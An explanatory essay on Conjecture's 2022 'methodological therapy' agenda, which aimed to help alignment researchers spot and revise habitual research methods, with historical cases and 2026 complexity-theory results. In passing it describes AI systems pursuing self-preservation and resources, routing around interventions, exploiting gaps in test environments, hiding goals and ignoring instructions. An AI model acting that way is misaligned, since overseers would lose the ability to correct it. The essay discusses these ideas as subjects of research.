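# Methodological Therapy: Conjecture's 2022 Agenda for Improving How Alignment Researchers Work

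## Why did Conjecture think alignment researchers needed help with their methods?

Methodological therapy means getting researchers to notice the habits that govern how they work, and then widening or replacing those habits with alternatives from the history of science. Three people at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed it in *Methodological Therapy* (September 2022) as a way to speed up work on AI alignment. Adam Shimi wrote the post, and the idea came out of his discussions with Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. Teixeira contributed the interviews and the focus on patterns actually in researchers' minds, while Clothiaux widened the range of alternatives and brought in much of the scholarly literature.

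Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, do what people intend. Some of their work consists of experiments on current models. Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on argument, definition and theory, and much of it appears on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Conjecture was formed in March 2022 with three founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, and five early employees, according to *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective on its first eight months. Most of the early group came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that does open-source AI research. Shimi had been an independent researcher and had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing. In its founding announcement, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (2022), the company said it would be a for-profit firm that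 would study large language models and also "embrace the unusual epistemology of the field". LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* (2022) lists the history and philosophy of alignment among the company's first three research directions, alongside two lines of work on language models and the insides of neural networks.

The team used "epistemology" to mean the study of how people produce knowledge and solve problems in practice. It cared about this because of a view of alignment that Shimi had been working out since the year before.

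### A cure for a disease nobody has caught

Shimi's *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (2021) begins by comparing alignment research to curing a disease that does not exist yet, with no patients to examine or test drugs on. Alignment researchers were trying to solve a problem that had not yet appeared, in a technology nobody had built, and Shimi wanted to know how they could tell whether they were making progress or just guessing.

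Conjecture thought alignment researchers needed help because the usual ways of producing knowledge, which Shimi calls epistemic strategies, are harder to apply in alignment. A scientist typically builds a model, uses it to make a prediction and checks the prediction against the world. An engineer facing a new problem tries the best available idea, sees how it fails, fixes it and tries again. Both strategies work so well that people can use them without thinking much about why they work. Alignment researchers can't complete either one, because they don't have the advanced AI that would confirm the prediction or break the design. They can still study toy versions and analogous systems, but then they need a further argument that the analogy holds. An earlier draft had concluded that science and engineering could do nothing for alignment. Shimi disowned that conclusion, but still held that the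 two strategies need more care than usual and that researchers should also use every other strategy they can find.

Shimi thought critics were too quick to dismiss unfamiliar methods. They would reject a forum post because it had no experiment or formalism, without asking whether its argument achieved its purpose. Ordinary scientists often work just as indirectly. Astronomers infer black holes from the light of infalling matter, and historians of Rome check texts against excavations. Alignment researchers could be hasty too, dismissing an experiment only because it used current technology. Machine learning researchers tended to assume that work resembling normal science would automatically be useful for alignment.

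To demonstrate a more patient reading, Shimi matched some well-known alignment arguments with strategies from theoretical computer science. One was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. Alex Turner and colleagues had turned this claim into theorems. They showed that, in environments with certain symmetries, if you shuffle which outcomes earn which rewards under a given goal, most of the shuffled versions make those intermediate aims part of the best plan.

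Shimi compared this with smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented to explain why the simplex algorithm runs fast in practice although it provably takes exponential time on its worst inputs. The bad inputs are like thin spikes on a plain, so slightly changing one gives an input that the algorithm solves quickly. In the alignment case, the spikes are the goals *without* the dangerous intermediate aims, which are the ones designers want to hit. The argument therefore doesn't require every goal to be dangerous. A critic could argue that people choose goals for AI in a way that aims straight at the spikes, or that they choose from a smaller space in which the spikes are broader.

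Shimi likewise interprets Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that competence and goals are independent, as something like a barrier in complexity theory. Complexity theorists have never settled whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), but they have proved barrier results showing that certain proof techniques cannot settle it on their own. On Shimi's reading, the orthogonality thesis blocks the argument that a sufficiently clever AI would understand what people meant and therefore do it, even if the thesis is literally false in some corner case.

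Another strategy is to prove that even an easy version of a problem is hard, since the harder version must then be hard too. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026) has since applied a similar strategy to alignment itself. It proves that once there are enough agents or enough candidate objectives to agree on, no amount of computing power or rationality removes the effort of reaching agreement. If perfectly rational agents can't avoid that effort, real ones probably can't either.

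One commenter argued that Shimi had engineering wrong, because modern engineers don't design bridges by tinkering. They use mathematics and materials science to go straight to a design they can validate. The commenter thought alignment researchers could do the same with formal methods, which prove properties of a program from a specification. Shimi replied that people built bridges by tinkering for thousands of years before they had the science, and that alignment doesn't have the science. A formal proof also needs a specification, and Shimi said that writing one for alignment was about as hard as proving that P and NP differ. I think the commenter is right about modern bridges, but this makes Shimi's problem worse, because going straight to a design requires more prior knowledge than tinkering does.

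### Six assumptions

Eight months later, Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) broke the difficulty into parts. Shimi took the phrase "epistemological vigilance" from three sociologists, who had taken it from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard. It means the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's methods. Sociologists need this habit because even a random survey relies on an assumption. Sampling people separately discards the detailed structure of who knows whom, which may be what matters.

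Shimi listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing. In the table, "optimization" means a system's ability to figure things out and change the world accordingly.

| Assumption | In plain words | Where it holds | Shimi's reason for doubt in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The forces involved have limits, and one can estimate them | Bridge design | Nobody knows a limit on how strongly an AI could optimize, short of the laws of physics |
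| Direct access | Researchers can experiment on the thing itself | Fluid physics, chemistry | AI systems of the relevant power did not exist |
| Iteration | It is safe to fail and try again | Space engineering, drug design | One failure could be catastrophic, with no chance to interrupt it |
| Relaxed ergodicity | Averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later | Gas molecules in a box | Strong optimization makes improbable states of the world probable |
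| Closedness | One can study the phenomenon apart from the rest of the world | Laboratory physics | A strong optimizer would exploit whatever the simplified model left out |
| Newtonian response | Push the system and it reacts in a straightforward, predictable way | Structural engineering | A system that pursues a goal can find another route when someone blocks the first |

Shimi was least happy with the last of these names. When a reader, Robert Kirk, asked what it meant, Shimi explained that the assumption lets you predict the result of an intervention without understanding the internal mechanism. The assumption can fail in cancer research, where a drug that blocks some of a tumour's signalling pathways may only push the cancer towards the others.

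The other assumptions fail elsewhere too. Theorists of distributed computing work with no limit on how long a message may take, and geologists cannot rerun the past. People who try to prevent nuclear war do not get a second attempt. In computer security, attackers can exploit a processor's power consumption, which formal models of the system usually omit. Shimi thought alignment was the only field where all six assumptions fail together. This is not entirely a coincidence, because all six doubts rest on the premise that some future AI will optimize the world very strongly. Someone who rejects that premise can keep most of the assumptions. Shimi asked readers only to consider and argue about the six, but an appendix gives Conjecture's position that all of them would break by default.

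The failures also make one another worse. Waiting to study advanced AI until it arrives, as is commonly suggested, deals with the lack of direct access only if the first encounter is survivable. The Apollo engineers could blow up engines and warp metal sheets until they had a rocket that worked, because the failures happened in tests. If a first failure with advanced AI could be final, researchers have to do much of the work before they have the system. The lack of bounds makes this harder, since nobody can say how bad a failed first try would be. A system that exploits details outside the model, or reroutes around interventions, has more ways of producing a future unlike the present, so the failures of closedness and Newtonian response also undermine relaxed ergodicity.

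Shimi offered three honest ways to deal with the missing bounds: solve the problem without any, find a real bound small enough to help, or enforce one on the AI. Shimi objected to picking a bound to make a proof work and then trusting it to hold, which is "not an argument, just a wish".

All of this describes the AI of 2022, and the lack of direct access is what has changed most since. Alignment researchers can now experiment on very capable systems, including agents that carry out long pieces of work alone, so they are no longer shut out from anything like their subject. Another comparison, which Shimi made in the comments of the 2021 post, now fits better than the one with the unknown disease. Shimi compared alignment to curing a disorder of the human brain with access only to the brains of much older species in our evolutionary line. Researchers in that position can run real experiments,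 but they don't know how far the results carry over.

That makes relaxed ergodicity matter more, because researchers can learn about a much stronger successor from a test on today's model only if the relevant behaviour persists. The doubt about iteration also still applies. Developers can correct a current model after it misbehaves, but Shimi was worried about the first failure that leaves nobody able to correct anything. No one has found a reassuring limit on what later systems could do, either. Researchers can now partly test closedness and Newtonian response by watching whether a capable model exploits a gap in its test environment or finds a way around a restriction.

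### Matching the method to the problem

If the usual strategies depend on assumptions, it makes little sense to ask which strategy is best in general. Shimi took this up in *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy* (2022), a complaint about three famous philosophers of science. Karl Popper held that scientists should give up a theory once evidence refutes it, but Copernicus and Galileo were right to persist with a moving Earth against apparent refutations. Thomas Kuhn tied mature science to a single paradigm, or shared framework, where Shimi saw many advances that came from several approaches running side by side. Paul Feyerabend found exceptions to every rule and concluded that "anything goes", and so missed the regularities that do exist. Shimi valued all three, but thought none had considered that a strategy might work in one field and fail in another. (Kuhn did describe an early period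 in which rival schools compete, so the charge applies mainly to his picture of mature science.)

The post takes an example from the physicist A. Zee. When physicists have to guess the function behind some data, they guess a dull one, such as a constant or an exponential, and they are usually right. Shimi calls this the dull function hypothesis. The same guess often fails for social processes and advanced machine learning tasks, because the underlying functions are far messier. Physicists therefore succeed partly because their problems are easier. Shimi uses the term "epistemic circumstances" for the features of a problem that determine which strategies can work on it.

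Shimi's *Levels of Pluralism* (2022), drawing on the work of the historian Hasok Chang, describes a harder problem that chemists faced. Early nineteenth-century chemists could measure that water yields one gram of hydrogen for every eight of oxygen. If water's formula is HO, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom; if it is H₂O, sixteen times. But they could not observe the formula or the atomic weights, and they needed each to work out the other. They resolved this by pursuing several systems at once, based on weights, gas volumes, electrolysis and chemical substitution, and by the 1860s these had largely converged. Einstein, by contrast, could use a narrow set of methods because a few strong principles led him towards the answer.

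At Conjecture, Shimi wanted to build a toolbox of many epistemic strategies, describing when each one works so that alignment researchers could choose the right one. But the essay on pluralism deliberately leaves out how hard people find it to keep several approaches in mind and how research groups would organize the work. Shimi preferred to find the ideal strategy first and deal with psychology and institutions later, but conceded that they might matter too much to postpone.

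By September the postponement had become a practical problem. The team admitted that it had failed to make its theory of impact clear, "both to ourselves and to well-meaning external reviewers". Most of all, it lacked a link between better models of how people produce knowledge and quick improvements in alignment research. The team had three members and was thinking in terms of 5 to 15 years. A complete account of scientific method could easily take longer than that, and the team had not yet shown how an incomplete one would help a researcher who was stuck.

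## How was methodological therapy supposed to work?

Before building anything, the team interviewed researchers to find out what they needed. It spoke to five established alignment researchers: John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Abram Demski and Steve Byrnes. It also spoke to some of Conjecture's researchers and to participants in Refine, the company's incubator for new conceptual alignment researchers, which Shimi ran.

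The interviewers asked about bottlenecks, and more generally about how people spent their time. Some interviewees named bottlenecks of their own accord. Others saw none, but could point to parts of their work that cost them a great deal. Four activities kept coming up, listed here from the most often mentioned to the least:

1. running experiments
2. formalizing intuitions, which means turning a hunch into exact definitions or mathematics
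3. unifying disparate insights into a coherent picture
4. proving theorems

Shimi's post doesn't include counts, a list of questions or transcripts, so readers can't tell whether experiments came first by a wide margin. They also can't tell whether the conceptual researchers mentioned experiments as often as Conjecture's staff, some of whom ran experiments on language models. The ranking is a rough impression from a small group, many of whom worked for Conjecture or were in its incubator.

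The team's reaction to the list was that none of the four activities is strictly necessary for producing knowledge, so it did not take the obvious course of speeding them up with, say, better software for experiments or a mathematician on call for proofs. Shimi gave a historical case for each activity in which someone had managed without it. Conjecture supported the inference with writing advice from the novelist Neil Gaiman: readers who say that something in a draft doesn't work are almost always right, but when they say exactly how to fix it they are almost always wrong. By analogy, researchers know which parts of their work give them trouble but may be wrong about how to fix them.

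Researchers could misjudge what they needed in two ways. A researcher stuck on a proof may not need one, because evidence that is easier to get would do. Or the researcher may need the activity but have too narrow an idea of it, like someone who thinks experiments are only for refuting hypotheses and so never runs one just to see what happens. The analogy favors the therapist a little, though, because Gaiman's readers are judging someone else's story, while a researcher who complains about proofs may already have tried the other routes and know why they failed. To tell these cases apart, the team had to find out how each researcher thought research should go.

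### When a method stops looking like a choice

The team used "methodology" to mean a pattern for what research should look like and when to do a given activity. Methodologies are useful, since someone with a good model of how proofs or experiments work can do more than someone without one. They become a problem when researchers cache them, as a computer stores a result to avoid computing it again. A researcher at first treats the method as a model that might not suit the problem, but later comes to see it as simply what research is, and has no reason to reconsider it unless it fails spectacularly.

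The post's main example is the idea that you need to prove a statement to learn whether it is true. Replying to a reader, Shimi described the hardened form as a rule that one must *always* do a given activity to do science. Conjecture thought methodologies almost always harden this way, in whole fields as well as in individuals. Nearly every science that formed after the early successes of physics copied the methods of physicists, even where they no longer worked. The textbook "scientific method" likewise leaves out where good hypotheses come from and much of what experiments can do.

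A former physicist wrote in the comments that, as a doctoral student, they had used their supervisor's method to get started quickly while trying to understand the reasons behind it. They spent less time examining their subfield's assumptions than they wanted to, partly because of the pressure to keep publishing and partly because accepting the assumptions opened up some enjoyable mathematics. Since they knew the assumptions were there, a conversation pointing them out would have helped less than a year free to study them.

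### Bachelard's obstacles

Shimi took the therapy metaphor from Gaston Bachelard, who studied physics before turning to philosophy and saw the history of science as a series of obstacles and ruptures. *Gaston Bachelard (1884–1962)*, a biography from Kingston University's Centre for Research in Modern European Philosophy, calls him arguably the central figure in twentieth-century French epistemology.

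In *La formation de l'esprit scientifique* (1938), Bachelard defined an epistemological obstacle as something in the act of knowing itself that slows or stops it. He excluded external difficulties, such as complicated phenomena and weak senses. One epistemological obstacle is the natural intuition that the resistance you feel when you push a piece of wood under water comes from the wood rather than the water. Students with this intuition find it hard to grasp Archimedes' principle, however often the teacher repeats the proof, until someone shows them what is wrong with the intuition.

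Obstacles can also come from good science. Bachelard observed that people remember an answer long after they have stopped asking the question it answered, and that intellectual habits that were once "useful and healthy" can come to hamper research. This is the closest idea in the book to a cached methodology.

Bachelard thought that scientists can't overcome an obstacle by gradually refining their earlier way of thinking and have to break with it, a step known as an epistemological rupture. One example Conjecture gave was relativity, for which Einstein first had to expose hidden assumptions about what it means for two events to be simultaneous. Another was Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism, which required them to give up the idea that bodies act on one another at a distance.

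Bachelard called the general approach the "philosophy of non", from *La philosophie du non* (1940). Shimi disliked the usual English translation, "philosophy of no", because the French word is also the "non" in "non-Euclidean". This second meaning suits the agenda better, because mathematicians found new geometries by dropping one of Euclid's assumptions, and nobody had to stop using Euclid's geometry.

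Most of Bachelard's obstacles concern what scientists believe, but some concern how they proceed. Several chapters of the 1938 book deal with bad explanations, such as explaining a property by positing a substance that has it, or attributing life to inanimate things. Others are closer to method and deal with trusting a first vivid observation, generalizing too early and measuring badly. Bachelard also remarked that in a long career he had never seen an educator change their method of teaching, which is an example of a cached methodology.

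Conjecture kept the structure of the idea but shifted its emphasis to procedure. Its own examples don't quite fit that emphasis, because simultaneity and action at a distance are beliefs about the physical world, although Shimi adds that the physicists who overturned them also worked differently from their peers. Beliefs and procedures also overlap. Someone who believes that "experiments are for falsifying hypotheses" will run different experiments from someone who doesn't.

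A larger difference concerns who the patient is. Rheinberger (2021), in *A Remark on Gaston Bachelard's Idea of a Psychoanalysis of Knowledge*, argues that Bachelard was analysing a collective, historical process, not an individual mind. Bachelard's evidence came from texts, chiefly seventeenth- and eighteenth-century works of natural philosophy. He also used the vocabulary of psychoanalysis very freely. Freud's name appears once in the 1938 book, in connection with a quotation from other writers, and a former patient of Freud's complained that Bachelard had understood nothing of psychoanalysis.

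Bachelard offers no technique for working with a living researcher, so the team would have had to invent one. The therapy metaphor still has some support in his 1938 book, where he writes that every scientific education should begin with an intellectual and emotional catharsis, and that teacher and pupil need a special psychoanalysis. Methodological therapy also shares the two purposes Rheinberger finds in Bachelard's analysis, which are to expose a hidden mechanism and to give people options for acting differently.

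### Six questions

The team organized the therapy around six "framing questions", which fall into three pairs.

| Purpose | Name | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the researcher | Epistemic aims | What is the researcher trying to accomplish? |
| | Cached methodologies | Which cached methodologies is the researcher following? |
| Search history for alternatives | Alternatives for epistemic aims | How did earlier scientists and inventors achieve the same aims, and with what other methods? |
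| | History of methodologies | Which methodologies have people used, what did these allow them to do, and how did they fail? |
| Guard against harm | Value of cached methodology | What purpose does the existing habit serve? |
| | Risks of methodological therapy | How could exposing or replacing the habit do damage? |

The first pair keeps the therapist talking to actual people. Without that, Conjecture thought, the work would become an academic exercise in sharing models only vaguely related to anyone's problem. A therapist who only listens can't help much either, so the team also wanted to study history. They would read with particular researchers in mind and could skip some traditional debates in the philosophy of science, such as whether theories describe a reality beyond what we can observe. The last pair is there because bad therapy hurts people. For example, a therapist who removed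 a habit without knowing its purpose might slow research down.

Researchers may not describe their own work accurately in conversation. The historian of science Friedrich Steinle, in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), warns that scientists' published accounts of their work often reveal more about their expectations and clichés than about what they did. Scientists tend to describe an investigation using concepts they acquired only by carrying it out. Steinle therefore prefers laboratory records and loose notes not meant for publication. A researcher with a cached methodology is likely to describe their work as if it had followed that methodology, so a therapist would do well to ask for their notebooks too.

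### An illustration: the researcher who only falsifies

Shimi's post doesn't describe a completed session, so the following case is invented. It is based on the post's passing example of someone who believes that experiments are only for falsification.

Suppose a researcher is studying a language model that follows instructions in some settings and quietly ignores them in others. The researcher says experiments are the bottleneck. Each one takes weeks because it needs a precise hypothesis and a prediction that could fail, and most of the hypotheses turn out uninteresting.

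The therapist starts with the researcher's aim. The researcher first says it is to test whether the model has a hidden goal. After some discussion, it becomes clear that they don't yet know what the behaviour depends on, or even whether the cases they have collected are all the same thing. They actually want a good way to sort the cases. This makes the cached methodology easier to see. The researcher counts a run as an experiment only if it tests a prediction, and regards changing the prompt to see what happens as playing around.

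Next, the therapist looks for someone who had a similar aim and pursued it differently. The chemist Charles Du Fay began experimenting on electricity in Paris in the 1730s, when people thought of it as a single power by which rubbed amber or glass attracted small objects. Some experimenters had also reported repulsion, but others disputed it. Du Fay tested every material he could get. In *A Letter from Mons. Du Fay* (1733), he reported that almost any solid body became electric when heated and rubbed, apart from metals and things that soften in the heat, though some hard woods had to be heated until they almost burned. He also reported that any body, including ice and a lighted coal, could pick up electricity from a charged glass tube nearby.

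He then found a rule that explained many of the confusing results. An electrified body attracts one that isn't electrified, passes some electricity to it, and then repels it. Gold leaf therefore jumped towards the glass tube, then flew off and hovered above it. But when Du Fay brought other electrified bodies up to the hovering leaf, he was astonished to find that glass repelled it and copal, a resin, attracted it. He tried more materials, found that they fell into two classes, and concluded that there were two electricities. He called them vitreous, found in glass, wool and hair, and resinous, found in amber, silk and paper. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract.

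Du Fay wrote that "Chance" had thrown this principle in his way, but he had made such a discovery more likely by varying the conditions so widely. He could hardly have set out to test the principle, because nobody had the concepts to state it. Steinle argues that to test any hypothesis, scientists need a reliable language in which to state it, design the experiment and judge the result. When they lack one, or unexpected results have cast doubt on the one they had, experiments help them build it. Steinle calls such experiments exploratory and counts Du Fay's distinction among their results. The imaginary researcher, who can't yet say which cases belong together, seems to be in the same position as Du Fay.

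The therapist also has to ask what each method is good for and how it fails, and the same letter from Du Fay contains an example. The English experimenter Stephen Gray had suggested that attraction depends on colour. Du Fay hung up nine silk ribbons of different colours and brought the tube near. It attracted the black one first, then the white, and the red last. With squares of gauze, the attraction passed through every colour except black and white. Du Fay was inclined to believe in the colour effect until three more experiments changed his mind. The differences vanished when he warmed the fabric, and also when he wetted it. When he used a prism to throw coloured light onto white gauze, the colours made no difference. He concluded that substances in the dyes had caused the differences.

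So Du Fay explored when he lacked the right concepts and tested when he had a clear claim. The ribbons also show why the imaginary researcher's habit is worth keeping. Exploration had produced a neat pattern with the wrong explanation, and Du Fay found the mistake by running experiments that could prove the explanation wrong. Someone probing a language model can vary far more things than Du Fay could, and will find many more neat patterns that mean nothing.

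Exploration can also fail in ways that Du Fay's success makes easy to overlook. The therapist knows about Du Fay because he found something, while people who tried every material they had and learned nothing are less well remembered. Shimi's post quotes a similar warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who told readers admiring Einstein's armchair reasoning to remember the famous cases where such reasoning failed. Du Fay could also repeat his experiments as often as he liked, because the worst he risked was a painful spark. The researcher can explore today's models in much the same way, but not a future system whose first serious failure might leave no chance to try again.

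The therapy is also risky, because the researcher might give up predictions altogether and spend a year collecting curiosities. Bachelard would have expected this, since he thought obstacles to science come in pairs and someone who avoids one is likely to run into its opposite. Other parts of the researcher's work may also depend on the old habit, as a commenter on Shimi's post pointed out, so even a good change would cause some friction at first. A sensible, modest outcome would be for the researcher to set aside some time to explore without predictions, use it to find a better way of sorting the cases, and then go back to testing.

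In the comments, Shimi agreed that replacing a researcher's methodology outright is a massive step, and probably premature without a deep understanding of both the researcher and how people produce knowledge. The early steps are instead to reveal the habit and show historical alternatives, so that other approaches start to seem credible.

### How little would be enough?

Given the team's timeline of 5 to 15 years, Shimi asked whether the agenda was "robust to scaling down", or whether a small part of it would still be useful. The team thought it would be, for two reasons. First, researchers with enough initiative could adapt better just by understanding their aims and habits, even if nobody could yet tell them which method to use when. Second, big advances in science had often come from relatively small changes in method, so partial progress should help early on.

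The first reason is fairly convincing. In the invented case, most of the benefit comes from noticing that the aim is to sort the cases, which requires a good conversation but not a complete theory of experiment. The second is weaker, because small changes in method that led nowhere are less likely to be remembered. There is also some tension with the warning about harm, because a team short of time would be tempted to answer the questions about habits and alternatives and skip those about what the habits were for. Shimi was not too worried, because the early steps are much less invasive than replacing a whole methodology, but said the team was still investigating the risks.

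The team was very small, so it chose to start with established researchers, expecting that whatever helped them would later help newcomers and the people who train newcomers. One commenter suggested starting with newcomers instead, since a failed experiment on a newcomer sets the field's research back less. Shimi replied that established researchers have a track record, which makes it easier to judge whether the therapy is helping, and that they have more practice at learning and using new models.

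The planned trial only partly followed this reasoning. The team would start with Conjecture's interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, and the Refine participants, then extend the therapy to more researchers, newcomers and field-builders. It also expected to learn from the trial, since the interviews had already given some structure to its scattered research. Both trial groups were easy to reach, but Refine existed to bring in new people, who had little or no track record in alignment to compare with. In the post, Shimi does not say how the team would judge whether the therapy had worked for the Refine participants.

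## Does the argument for methodological therapy hold up?

Conjecture doubted that speeding up the four costly activities from its interviews was the right kind of help, because someone in the past had managed without each of them. Shimi gave one short case per activity:

- Albert Einstein worked out special and general relativity without new experiments. He started from the known laws of physics, which already summed up a great deal of earlier data.
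- Michael Faraday found the key principles of electromagnetism without formalizing them, by doing careful experiments and picturing lines of force geometrically.
- The designers of the International Temperature Scale gave thermometers a sound basis without unifying everything. They interpolated between 14 scales and ranges, using several polynomials of degree 15.
- Complexity theorists gathered evidence that P does not equal NP without proving it, by connecting the question to many other problems.

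Shimi said which activity each case skipped. The other columns in this table are an interpretation.

| Case | Costly activity skipped | Costly activities used | What made the shortcut possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | New experiments | Formalizing, unifying | Reliable laws based on earlier data |
| Faraday | Formalizing | Experiments | Direct access to electricity and magnets |
| Temperature scale | Unifying | Formalizing (the polynomials), experiments (the measurements) | Readings steady enough to join with curves |
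| P ≠ NP | Proving the main claim | Formalizing, unifying, proving many other theorems | Exact definitions, so that theorists could prove links between problems |

A former physicist objected in the comments that every case used at least one of the four activities, so the cases could also be evidence that the activities matter. Physicists also divide the labour, so a theorist who never enters a laboratory doesn't show that physics can do without laboratories. Faraday's case supports this objection, since James Clerk Maxwell later supplied the mathematics.

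The objection is logically sound. Shimi gives one example for each activity of someone who managed without it. These examples don't support the much stronger claim that someone managed without all the activities. A small restaurant may be able to open when any one of its staff is ill, but not when they all are.

Shimi replied that this was the post's only point, since it was written against the belief that science *always* requires a given activity. Sometimes, Shimi said, there is a shortcut, or the researcher is at a different stage of the problem. The physicist agreed, but had thought it was obvious that you don't need to do all four. If it isn't, the physicist added, a lot of science must be cargo-culting, which means copying the outward form of research without the reasons for it.

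So the case for therapy depends less on Einstein and Faraday than on how many alignment researchers follow such a rule, and we can't learn that number from history. The interviews might have revealed it, but Conjecture reported only what researchers found burdensome, not whether they had considered doing without it.

Even a researcher who follows the rule benefits only if the alternative takes less effort. Einstein avoided experiments by doing very hard theoretical work, and Faraday avoided mathematics by experimenting. Both replaced one activity on the list with another, and the interviewed researchers found the replacements demanding too.

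### Evidence without proof

The P versus NP case needs a closer look because AI systems have since settled several related questions. Shimi's main example of the indirect evidence was the breakdown of approximation algorithms, which look for nearly optimal answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes evidence of this kind in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*. Theorists have sorted a vast number of problems into those with fast algorithms and those as hard as anything in NP. The two groups repeatedly come so close that a different value for a single parameter would have merged them, yet no problem ever crosses from one to the other. Aaronson compares this to an "invisible electric fence" between them.

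One of Aaronson's examples is Set Cover, which asks for the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. With n elements, a simple method gets within a factor of about ln n of the best answer. Theorists have proved that beating this factor by any fixed percentage is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to do it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. The case for P ≠ NP therefore relies on more proof than it seems to, because the links between problems are theorems and only the central claim is unproved.

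People can also see a barrier to better algorithms where none exists. *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* (2014), a reply to Aaronson, suggests that a similar argument might once have led people to think that semidefinite programs, a broad family of optimization problems, had no fast algorithm. Leonid Khachiyan's ideas later led to one. Bill Gasarch gives another example in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow. From 1976, the best fast method for one version of the travelling salesman problem guaranteed a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some theorists thought 1.5 was optimal and tried to prove that beating it would imply P = NP. In 2020, Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan lowered the factor by 1/10³⁶.

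In October 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved a much more important belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by finding an algorithm for 3-SAT that is faster than the hypothesis allows. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three parts each. The hypothesis was that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Complexity theorists widely believed this but had not proved it.

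Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains the result. Up to constant factors, the exponent in the new running time is n × (log log n)/√(log n) instead of cn. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn however small c is. The algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. It also gives no new result for some other NP problems, including the travelling salesman problem.

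Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that two more of his favourite hardness assumptions were disproved that month, and that AI proved a fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture. One of the disproved assumptions was that no algorithm can take substantially fewer than n² steps to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that sum to zero. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps.

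Gasarch also published a note from two years earlier on why people believed these assumptions. He gave two main reasons for believing P ≠ NP: many people had failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, and the Cook–Levin theorem shows that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. He found the theorem more compelling than the failures. For the three assumptions that were later refuted, he could point to failed attempts but had no such theorem, though he wrote that he wished he did.

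This partly supports Shimi's choice of example, since the connections between problems were better evidence than the failures. But the three-number assumption failed even though some 15 to 20 problems depended on it. Equivalent problems are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because if one fast algorithm would solve them all, thousands of failures to find it are not fully independent.

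Practical experience helped very little with 3-SAT. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculates that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Nobody could have discovered that the hypothesis was false by running this algorithm on real inputs. Alignment researchers face a similar difficulty when they test today's models to learn about much stronger ones.

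Anthropic proved the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in November, but Fortnow warns in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he writes that he still believes P ≠ NP and that efficiently finding a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack doesn't seem possible to him, but he acknowledges that this isn't a proof.

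Complexity theorists limited the damage by stating their results in the form "if the hypothesis is true, then ...". When the hypothesis was disproved, they knew which results had lost their support, though those results may still be true. A researcher who gives up on a proof after talking to a therapist would need to state their assumptions just as clearly. Indirect evidence is often good enough for deciding what to work on, but it is a poor reason to deploy an AI system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

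Proofs have also become easier to produce. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, although its AI solved under a tenth of the problems it tried. Conjecture had passed over the obvious remedy of giving researchers more help with proofs, and that help is now partly available. But the AI worked on problems that people had already stated exactly. Alignment researchers often get stuck earlier, while turning an intuition into something they can prove, and Conjecture's interviewees mentioned formalizing more often than proving.

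### Borrowing from other sciences

If Shimi was right that a method works only in suitable circumstances, a therapist who offers Faraday's methods to an alignment researcher could be repeating the mistake of the sciences that copied physics. Shimi also thought alignment was unusual because six common assumptions fail there together. If that is true, no past science resembles alignment closely enough to supply a ready-made method, but if alignment is more ordinary, its researchers have less need of special help.

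Conjecture intended to adapt historical methods to alignment, and a method can work in a new field if the conditions it relies on hold there. Geologists can't rerun the past, so they reason from the traces it left. Someone who can't experiment on a future AI might learn from how they do this. But an AI might change its behaviour because someone is studying it, which rocks don't do. A method that works without one assumption may depend on another that also fails in alignment, so the methodological therapist has to check them all.

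The four historical cases vary in this respect. Einstein could start from laws of physics he had good reason to trust, but alignment researchers have nothing comparable. Faraday's approach suits alignment better than it did in 2022, because researchers can now experiment directly on very capable models.

*There is no royal road to alignment*, an essay by someone who works in the philosophy of science, questions whether alignment is so unusual. The author argues that people working on a problem tend to think it unique, and that comparing alignment with episodes from the history of science might weaken that impression. That would make it easier to borrow methods from other sciences. But the author also thinks that social factors make it hard to credit discoveries to good thinking alone, and that we need many historical examples to infer a pattern with confidence. Four brief cases are therefore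 limited evidence for methodological therapy.

Another commenter on Shimi's post expected to borrow only useful bits of information from other fields, not whole sets of methods, and suggested interviewing a few carefully chosen researchers outside alignment. A group of habits can fit together so well that changing any one of them makes things worse, even though a very different group would work better. If most alignment researchers use some method, the therapist could find people who do without it and ask how they get the same results and what else they do differently.

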